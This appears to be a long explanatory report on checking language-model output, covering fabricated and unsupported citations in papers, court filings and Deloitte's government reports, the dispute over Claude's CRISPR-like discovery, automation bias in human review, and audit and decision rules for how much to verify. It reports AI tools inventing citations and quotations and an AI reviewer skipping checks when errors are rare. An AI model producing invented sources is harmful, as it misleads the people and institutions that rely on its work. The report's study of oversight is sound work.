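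Peer reviewers miss fabricated references too. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting them, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and in January 2026 reported at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 of them, about 1%. A month earlier it had scanned 300 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, and found fabrications in about 50. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the ICLR papers had not yet passed review and may not have been a random sample. The NeurIPS organisers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true of background references, but readers need to know if a paper's argument depends on a result that no one published.

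If a search for a cited source fails, the reader has reason to ask for a copy, which anyone who relied on the source ought to have. The failure does not prove that the citation is false, because a court may not have published the decision or the writer may have mistyped the year.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Looking up a citation shows only that the source exists. A brief can quote a real judgment word for word and still mislead if the quoted sentence comes from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument.

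In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four search engines built on language models. About 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools that search real databases gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

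These systems are all old by the standards of late 2026, so current rates may be much lower. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled studies of medical journals and estimated that human authors also misreport the source in about 17% of statements that cite one, and that roughly half of these errors are serious. The studies of models and of people used different kinds of text and different rules for what counts as support, so their figures don't show which are worse at representing sources.

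Software can confirm in seconds that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but this doesn't show that the case supports the argument. Deciding that may take a lawyer an hour, and two lawyers may disagree. For a document with hundreds of citations, the practical approach is to have software check all of them and have lawyers read a random sample of the cases.

### Predictions that an experiment must test

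In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design proteins to bind tightly to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Each design was a prediction, and two outside firms produced and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, cites one firm's account that 354 of the 1,320 designs, about 27%, bound to their targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others.

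Claude was therefore wrong about nearly three-quarters of its designs, but the project still succeeded. The laboratory discards the failures, and nobody has to trust Claude about the other 354 because the laboratory tested them. The model's reliability still affects how many designs a laboratory has to test. It tests about four for each one that works at a 27% success rate, and seven to ten at the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. The experiments also take weeks, and a protein that binds to its target still needs much more development before it could become a drug.

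A dispute that began in September 2026 involved claims that were harder to settle. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It made several claims that need different checks.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude's agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed such an enzyme's gene beside a partner gene and a long run of repeated DNA, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anyone with the sequence can count the repeats without relying on Claude's report.

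Nobody could look up what the system does, because its function had not been documented. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and in early October its function was still unknown. The resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to run more experiments, but it does not show that the system can edit genes.

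Anthropic wrote that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who has worked at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, a Turkish news agency's summary of a New York Times story, reports that Mestre's team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Claude in its research. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result through its own reasoning or had drawn on the team's work.

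Anthropic answered that it knew of no published study describing the system, and that it does not train Claude on what users type or let its biology team see records of it. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

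If the Copenhagen team's dated files describe the repeats, the team saw them first, though Anthropic may still have been the first to publish. Whether Claude worked independently is harder to establish. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper by Anthropic scientists Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats. The transcripts are good evidence that nobody pointed Claude to the answer during the search. They are weaker evidence that Claude had not learned of the pattern in training, because a model that had might have produced a similar transcript. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word about its training data, although Mestre has offered no evidence that the data included the team's conversations.

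### Relying only on checkable claims

People could adopt a strict rule of relying on a model's claim only when someone can check it independently. They would then need no explanation of how the model works, no validation study and no working copy of the model. In court, the rule would avoid most of the difficulties that draft Rule 707 tries to solve. But it would also have to require that someone does the check, because every invented case in Charlotin's database could have been checked.

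The rule would exclude most of what people want from models, most clearly claims of completeness. If a model quotes an exclusivity clause, a person can read the quotation in two minutes. If it reports that a contract has no such clause, there is no quotation to check, as with a blank cell in the lease table. Anthropic's belief that nobody had described the enzyme system earlier has the same problem.

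In the economists' set of 5,000 contracts, the model marked 300, of which 200 really had the clause, and it missed 50 others. Reading the 300 quoted clauses takes ten hours and removes all 100 false marks, so the error rate falls from 3% to 1%. But the total is no more accurate, because the true number is 250 and the count has gone from 300 to 200. The economists can now state that at least 200 contracts have the clause. Finding the 50 missing ones would mean reading the other 4,700 contracts, which would take about 2,350 hours.

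Summaries would also fail the rule. Bot Mutiny describes an English criminal case in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement written "to achieve the highest sentence". Even if every fact in the statement had matched the transcript, the emphasis would still have come from the officer's instruction. The rule also excludes judgements, such as whether a retail chain is reasonably certain to renew a lease, because no lookup can settle them.

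Auditors, courts and scientists rely on property valuers and doctors whose opinions nobody can check against a source, because of their training, their record and the consequences they face if they are careless. A model can have a measured record too, so an output that cannot be checked without trusting the model may still deserve some reliance.

The rule is more useful as advice on what to ask a model for. The manufacturer could ask the model for the clause number and exact wording behind each minimum payment. Software could then confirm within minutes that the quoted words appear in the right contracts, and a reviewer would only have to judge what each clause means and whether an amendment elsewhere has changed it. If the output lists no minimum payment for a contract, there is no clause to review, so the company still has to decide how many of those contracts someone should read in full.

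## Human review and who answers for the output

The clause numbers and quotations that the manufacturer could request from its model are useful only if somebody reads them. Rules about AI often call for "human oversight", which covers both review and responsibility. Review means that a person checks an output before it is used, and it succeeds if that person finds the errors. Responsibility means that a named person or firm bears the consequences of any error the reviewer misses.

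Human review and responsibility for the output can each exist without the other. If a temporary worker rereads 500 of the contracts and corrects twelve amounts, the total becomes more accurate, but nobody will fine or sue that worker over the remaining mistakes. The finance director who signs the accounts may never have opened a contract, but could lose their job if the total is badly wrong.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

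In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The list is in emails and letters that DEWR later released. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article by Carolyn Adams that appears not to exist. It had also given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to justify a software design principle. According to the complaint, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic who alerted the media as Chris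 Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, and reports that Deloitte had also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI tools only for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI was a cause, and asked the firm to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of the contract price.

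In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for its staff's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm was already responsible because it had signed a contract and put its name on the report. Nobody had looked up the books the report cited, which would have taken a few minutes in a library catalogue.

Before it sent this letter, Deloitte carried out an independent review under its chief risk officer, corrected the footnotes and the summary of the court case, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department published the new version on 3 October. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026. The notice does not specify the corrections, which may be minor, but Deloitte had strong reason to get the October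 version right.

Other governments have had similar problems with Deloitte. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attributed fake studies to real researchers. A watchdog there has said it cannot investigate (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Western Australia wants a refund for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

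### The Financial Reporting Council's guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, addressed AI tools that audit firms use themselves in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), issued in March. It wrote for the central teams that build the tools, and divided the risks to an audit into three kinds:

- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong or leaves something out.
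- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it. For example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes the summary as complete and never looks for other obligations.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's procedure fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. A firm might, for instance, overrate weak evidence about every contract when it replaces stronger evidence about a sample.

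Audit firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design and development, certification (testing a tool for a particular use before releasing it), staff education and governance, and human review. The FRC expects "appropriate confidence" in the output, which depends on how the auditor will rely on it, and sets no required accuracy. Firms can justify doing less of one type of work if they do more of another. For example, a lighter review may be enough if a tool did well in testing and staff know how to use it. When auditors write their own prompts, the firm may need to review more because it learns less from central testing.

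One of the FRC's two examples concerns contracts. Auditors who test revenue usually read a sample of a company's contracts, and an imaginary firm wants a tool to select those most likely to have led to misstated revenue. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each contract into numbered passages.
2. A language model, following a prompt written in advance, extracts the passages that may signal risk. Some signals are plain, such as a refund term or an unusually long contract.
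3. Other signals need judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. The model assesses each type with a separate prompt.
4. Ordinary software weights the signals and adds them into a score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and can see which signals raised its score.

The firm has accounting specialists help write the prompts and set the weights. Before release, it tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool. These tests include deliberately ambiguous contracts, to check whether the model refers them to a person. The firm also trains staff on when to use the tool and which tests to perform on the selected contracts.

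The firm needs reasonable assurance that revenue is free of material error. It knows how much its other procedures provide, and the contract review must provide the rest. How much the review provides depends on how well the tool finds risky contracts and how thoroughly auditors test them, so the firm can use the assurance it still needs to decide how good the tool must be. Lowering the tool's threshold for flagging contracts catches more risky ones but gives the auditors more to read.

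Suppose a refund term adds 3 points, a doubtful delivery obligation adds 4, and the threshold is 5. A contract with both scores 7, and an auditor reads it. If the model overlooks the refund term, the contract scores 4 and may go unread. In the FRC's example, auditors check that the selection fits what they know about the company, answer questions that the model refers to them, and watch for signs of risk in the other contracts while testing the selected ones. They are not required to review the scores contract by contract. These steps are unlikely to reveal the missed refund term, because the model would not refer a passage it had overlooked. The firm relies on its earlier tests to estimate how often this happens. It could also have auditors read a random sample of the unselected contracts. The example doesn't include this step, but the FRC notes that its examples leave out some measures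 a real firm might need.

The FRC's other example is a tool that summarises board minutes, and its output gets a much stronger review. Auditors must read the minutes as well as the summary, so they can notice an omission. The tool saves less time, but it may draw attention to something the auditor would have missed. The imaginary firm considered a more complex system with a lighter review but rejected it because it doubted that current models could be consistent enough.

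The FRC also publishes the guidance as a web page that an AI tool converted from the PDF. A notice warns that nobody has verified the conversion and that readers should not treat the page as authoritative. The FRC thus takes no responsibility for the page, but this does little harm because the notice directs readers to an official version.

### Practitioners' criticism and the IAASB's first guide

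*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports practitioners' views. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, welcomed the guidance's three categories of risk but was disappointed that it covered automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine produces, in "just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions the bias in several places, but it recommends training in "strategies for avoiding it" without listing them. It comes closest when it suggests that reviewers form their own view and compare it with the output.

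Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics at ICAEW, pointed out that small firms have no specialist teams to design and certify tools. A small firm that buys a tool therefore depends more on its own review, but may have fewer people to do it.

The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in the eight roundtables the board held in late 2025 regarded having a human in the loop as non-negotiable, even as tools become more autonomous. On 11 November 2026 the board published the first of four guides, which explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes its life cycle, and sets out what the firm and the audit team are each responsible for. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the guides add no requirements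 but help firms apply existing standards, including ISA 220 (Revised), under which the partner in charge takes overall responsibility for an audit's quality. The board expects its guide to using and overseeing tools during an audit to come out in April or May 2027.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the main American accountants' body, issued guidance on AI for auditors. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that it covers both companies' use of AI and auditors' own.

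### Lawyers, experts and authors

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies under Rule 11 that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis. The lawyer therefore has a duty to check the filing and can be punished for failing to do so. In the early cases of invented citations, lawyers often said they had not known AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that this excuse has been much weaker since 2024, when the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and several state opinions directed lawyers to understand the tools before using them for clients.

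*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. It also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Westlaw's reputation as a legal database may have made checking seem unnecessary.

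An expert witness has to give the reasons for an opinion and defend them under questioning. Stanford professor Jeff Hancock stood by his opinions, although his declaration cited two invented articles. The judge still excluded the declaration, because Hancock's willingness to answer for it did not make up for the failure to check it.

Journals apply the same principle by refusing to list AI as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The people who used the chatbot remain responsible and usually have to disclose that they used it.

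*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is unusually frank about Claude's role. Claude helped draft and edit the code and manuscript, helped the first author understand the code it had written, and checked the code against the manuscript. The authors state that they reviewed and verified everything and take full responsibility. Readers therefore know who is responsible, but not how independent the review was. If Claude misunderstood a calculation when writing the code, it could have repeated the mistake when explaining the code.

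### How well people catch a machine's errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes what it considers the clearest experiment on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

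The suggestions were simulated, not produced by a language model, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. Fluent prose might strengthen the bias, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. It also cites evidence that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

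Some groups are more prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured it as how often people followed incorrect advice, and found a rate of 9.0% among members of the American public and 3.9% among West Point cadets. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four. The four without it all had experts do tasks from their own work, while five of the nine with it used online workers who had no stake in the answer and knew little about the subject.

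These experiments mostly measure errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who accepts a blank cell in the lease table makes an error of omission, and so does an auditor who never opens a contract with a low score.

Long outputs make errors harder to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of a computer-using AI agent. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps interspersed with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A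 firm that judged the new display by its reviewers' confidence would have wrongly concluded that it made their checking more accurate.

Questioning the model is not a reliable remedy either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who discussed a question with a language model answered more accurately than the model alone. Some people noticed the model contradicting itself and rightly lost confidence in its answer. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a stronger model may contradict itself less often.

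The evidence on time pressure is thinner. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a small study of programmers at hackathons (events where teams build software against the clock), found that those who preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces stopped doing so when time ran short. Scientific peer review is under similar strain. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that GPTZero found invented citations in about 50 conference submissions, each of which three to five experts had reviewed without noticing them.

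*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers usually keep approving items at the normal rate with little or no examination, and that outsiders cannot see the difference. For example, an employee with one working day to approve a retail chain's 1,200 leases has 24 seconds for each. The employee will have approved all 1,200 by evening, although checking one lease with several amendments can take an hour.

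### Whether responsibility makes review effective

People who favour putting a named person in charge often assume that someone who will suffer for an error will look harder for it, and there is evidence for this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers gave some participants access to AI advice, and in three of the studies paid some of them for accuracy. People with the advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Payment led them to seek and follow the advice less often and improved their accuracy, especially when AI was available. It made them only slightly more willing to admit that they did not know, and they remained far less willing than people without AI.

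A test of AI reviewers separates effort from ability more cleanly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts by another model and could look up lines in the company's statements. It caught none of 25 faulty drafts with no lookups, 8 with one, 12 with three and all 25 with nine, which was enough to see every line. When researchers told it truthfully how common errors were, it usually made either all nine lookups or none, and it began checking at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the result suggests that as good tools make errors rarer, reviewers have less reason to look and an error is more likely to get through.

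In this task, effort was enough because a reviewer who looked at the right line could see every error. Deloitte's invented books were the same type of error, and reviewers with a stronger motive to check would probably have caught them. The misuse of Carney's article was harder to catch because only someone who read the article would notice it. Some of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also found misleading case summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

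Wanting to catch errors helps even less when the output gives no sign of them. The very experienced radiologists presumably cared about getting the mammograms right, but they still rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong. An auditor who faces a fine has a strong reason to find the contract whose refund term the model missed, but cannot distinguish that contract's low score from the others.

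Sanctions on lawyers have not stopped invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contained invented citations, and the number grew every year. In a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, 1,264 of 2,203 cases date from 2026. This growth is limited evidence that sanctions fail to deter, because the use of AI has grown too, and many of the filers represent themselves and may never have heard of the sanctions.

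Better tools can give reviewers who are motivated to check outputs some of the ability they lack. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. All five models struggled with the subtler errors. A lawyer would have to check every alarm and still read the cases to find the errors that the model missed.

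The order of work can help too. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing it, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task. The retail chain could have a lawyer read 60 leases and list their renewal options before opening the model's table. A blank cell in the table then couldn't influence the lawyer's reading, although the model would save no time on those 60 leases.

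Responsibility is most useful when it falls on someone who can change the process. A finance director who is responsible for the lease table can pay for that lawyer's time and require the model to quote its sources. An employee with 24 seconds per lease can do neither, so making that employee sign for the result would only determine who gets blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

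## How much verification the stakes call for

How much people check a language model's output should depend on the stakes, meaning the losses that follow if they rely on a false claim or reject a true one. Auditors collect more evidence where the risk of a material error is higher. American courts apply the same reliability test for admitting evidence whatever the stakes, but require more proof for a verdict when more is at risk. Scientists mostly follow conventions that ignore the consequences of a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

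### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. It has three components:

- **Inherent risk (IR)** is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
- **Control risk (CR)** is the risk that those controls will not prevent the error or catch it in time.
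- **Detection risk (DR)** is the risk that the auditor's own tests of the figure will miss it.

Auditors often write audit risk as the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk (AR = IR × CR × DR). They cannot change the company's inherent or control risk, so they reduce detection risk by doing more or better work. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* and the international *ISA 330* require more persuasive evidence when the auditor assesses the risk as higher. For example, *ISA 330* suggests that when the risk is high, an auditor might read a contract and also confirm its terms with the other party.

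Suppose the retail chain's auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% for the lease table and sets inherent risk at 100%. If tests show that the chain's controls would catch a material error about half the time, control risk is 50%, and detection risk can be 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the auditor does not rely on the controls, control risk is 100% and detection risk must be 5%.

These percentages determine how many leases the auditor reads. Suppose the total would be materially wrong only if at least 5% of the leases were wrong. In that case, a random sample of n leases would have at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing all the wrong ones. The auditor needs to read 59 leases to bring that chance down to 5%, but only 45 to bring it down to 10%. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, allows a smaller sample when other tests could also catch the error. If comparing the rents with last year's payments would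 miss a material error only 30% of the time, the sample can have a 33% chance of missing it and the combined chance will still be about 10%, so 22 leases are enough.

The appendix to AS 2315 warns that the audit risk model is not a complete formula, and its inputs are judgements. However, a different judgement can have a fairly small effect on the sample size. An auditor who put control risk at 40% instead of 60% would read 41 leases instead of 49.

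More seriously, multiplying the risks assumes they are independent. If one model in the chain checks another's lease table, and the auditor then checks it with a similar model, both checks may miss the same renewal options. Suppose the chain's check misses half of the errors and the auditor's misses 10%. If the checks were independent, 5% of errors would get past both. With the average correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found, 8.75% would.

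The auditor accounts for the size of the possible loss by setting a tolerable misstatement, the largest error in one account that would not make the accounts as a whole misleading. If errors in only 1% of the leases would be too many, the sample rises from 59 to 299. Under AS 2315, the auditor also individually examines any item for which sampling is too risky, such as a lease so large that an error in it alone could exceed the limit. The auditor then adds up the errors projected from all the samples, because several small errors can together be material.

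### What the draft of ISA 330 would change

According to the AUASB summary, the 2026 draft of ISA 330 would let auditors test only the controls over some lower-risk balances. For a significant risk, an auditor who doesn't test controls would still have to test individual items, such as leases, because comparing totals is not enough.

The draft also prohibits auditors from favouring evidence that supports the company's figures. After testing, they would have to "stand back" and evaluate whether the evidence is sufficient for the risks they identified.

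The present rule, which requires auditors to test every material balance directly, protects against a mistaken risk assessment. An auditor who wrongly considers the lease table low-risk must still test it, and may discover the missing renewal options. Under the draft, the same auditor might test only the controls, and the final evaluation is unlikely to reveal errors that nobody looked for. But testing safe balances takes time away from risky ones. New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, the XRB, expects the changes to support more focused audit work (*Audit evidence & Risk response*, 2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final standards, so most companies' audits would first apply them to the 2030 accounts.

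### Standards of proof

Under Rule 702, a federal judge applies the same test in a contract dispute as in a murder trial, asking whether an expert's method is more likely than not reliable. The stakes affect the standard of proof, which applies to the whole case at the end. Most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence. A state needs clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, and prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties.

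A good reason not to make the admission test stricter as the stakes rise is that weak items of evidence can be convincing together. A model's transcript of a poor recording might be only 70% likely to be right about a threat. That transcript could not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt on its own, but it might together with fingerprints and a witness. If every item had to meet the criminal standard, juries would lose such evidence.

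This reasoning is weaker when the model's output is most of the case, because the verdict then depends on jurors discounting it properly. High stakes also do not seem to make judges more careful about what they admit. The National Research Council's 2009 report on forensic science found that judges rarely excluded expert testimony offered by prosecutors.

### Whether stakes belong in science

In many sciences, a result counts as statistically significant if data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Particle physicists usually wait for five standard deviations, or about one chance in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery. These conventions vary by field rather than by the consequences of a wrong result, so a study of word choice and a study of a drug's side effects may both use 5%.

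In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

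Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should state how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single amount of evidence is right for all of them. Rudner had already answered a version of this argument by pointing out that a scientist who states that a hypothesis is 90% probable has accepted another claim, about the probability, on evidence that is also imperfect.

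Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion that scientists make value judgments in the case of those who advise policymakers. Advisers have to express what they know in a form that others can use. A scientist choosing between "likely" and "very likely" has to consider which mistake would be worse.

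Heather Douglas, who revived the debate under the name "inductive risk", pointed out in 2000 that such choices begin long before the conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence is enough but not to serve as evidence, so a company's hope that its drug is safe is no reason to believe that it is.

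A prompt can contain the same kind of choice. If the economists tell a model to mark an exclusivity clause "only when certain", it will mark fewer clauses than if they ask for every possible one. A reader who sees only the total cannot correct for that choice. Jeffrey's advice becomes workable if the economists publish the prompt, the labels and the measured error rates, so that a reader who needs greater confidence can recheck the doubtful contracts.

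Similar judgements arise in tests of AI itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition in which researchers tried to predict children's later circumstances, with poor results. Governments may pass up more effective policies if people wrongly conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable, and may spend money on algorithms that harm those they should help if people wrongly conclude the opposite.

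### A rule for relying and a rule for checking

Suppose relying on a claim brings a gain B if it is true and a loss L if it is false, and that doing nothing brings neither. If the claim has a probability p of being true, the expected result of relying on it is pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (L + B)

Under the reliance rule, an output should be relied on only if p, the probability that it is correct, is high enough for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. If the loss from relying on a wrong output would be 99 times the gain from relying on a correct one, p must exceed 99%. If the loss and gain are equal, p must exceed 50%. This matches the preponderance standard in civil cases, where wrongly awarding $1 million is about as bad as wrongly refusing it. William Blackstone, the 18th-century jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent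 person suffer. Taken literally, this ratio gives a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%, although American courts do not define reasonable doubt as a percentage.

The checking rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Let e be the probability that the claim is wrong, c the chance that a check catches the error, and C the cost of the check. Relying without a check has an expected loss of eL. With a check, only the missed errors do harm, so the expected loss is e(1 − c)L, plus the cost C. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

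e × c × L > C

Suppose a model gets 2% of contract terms wrong, a paralegal catches 90% of its errors, and checking a term costs £40. Checking a term is worthwhile when an uncaught error in it would cost more than about £2,200, because 0.02 × 0.9 × £2,200 is about £40.

Weak checking raises that threshold. If the paralegal catches only half of the errors, as a tired reviewer might, the check is worth £40 only for losses above £4,000. The firm should then find a better check, such as reading the contract before seeing the model's answer, because the term is no safer to rely on. Uncertainty about the error rate lowers the threshold. If the 2% comes from a small sample and the true rate could be 5%, a cautious firm would check any term that could cost it more than about £890.

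The two rules work together when a claim is not reliable enough to use unchecked. Suppose relying on a term saves £100 if it is right and loses £9,900 if it is wrong. The reliance rule then requires the term to be at least 99% likely to be right, but the model is right only 98% of the time, so relying on its terms unchecked loses £100 on average. Terms that pass the paralegal's check are right about 99.8% of the time. Relying only on those terms gains about £38 on average for each term checked, after the £40 cost of the check.

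A second check is worth less because most of the errors are already gone. About 0.2% of terms that pass the first check are still wrong. If a second paralegal also catches 90% of those, another £40 check is worthwhile when an error would cause a loss above about £22,000. But the remaining errors are the ones the first paralegal found hard to see, and if the second catches only 20% of them, the threshold rises to about £98,000.

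### The FDA's framework for AI in drug decisions

Companies rarely know these quantities well enough to use the formulas directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a method that uses rankings instead. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), issued as a draft in January, covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office work, such as drafting documents, that does not affect patients or results. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated in October, still lists the FDA document as a nonbinding draft.

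The framework has seven steps. The company first defines the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will count. Next, it assesses the risk, plans how to establish that the model is credible for that use, carries out the plan and documents the results. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate.

The risk depends on model influence, which is how much weight the model's output carries compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. The same model can therefore be low-risk in one use and high-risk in another.

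In the FDA's first example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. Nothing else would inform the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. In the other example, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right amount. A wrong amount could cause medication errors, so consequence is high, but the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch, so influence is low and the risk is medium.

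Suppose a language model reads the doctors' notes on 2,000 patients in a drug trial and marks whether each patient fainted. The company first uses these labels to choose which hospitals need more training in recording side effects. The risk is low because the hospitals also file standard forms and a mistake would waste only an afternoon. A doctor could read 60 notes to check that the labels are broadly right.

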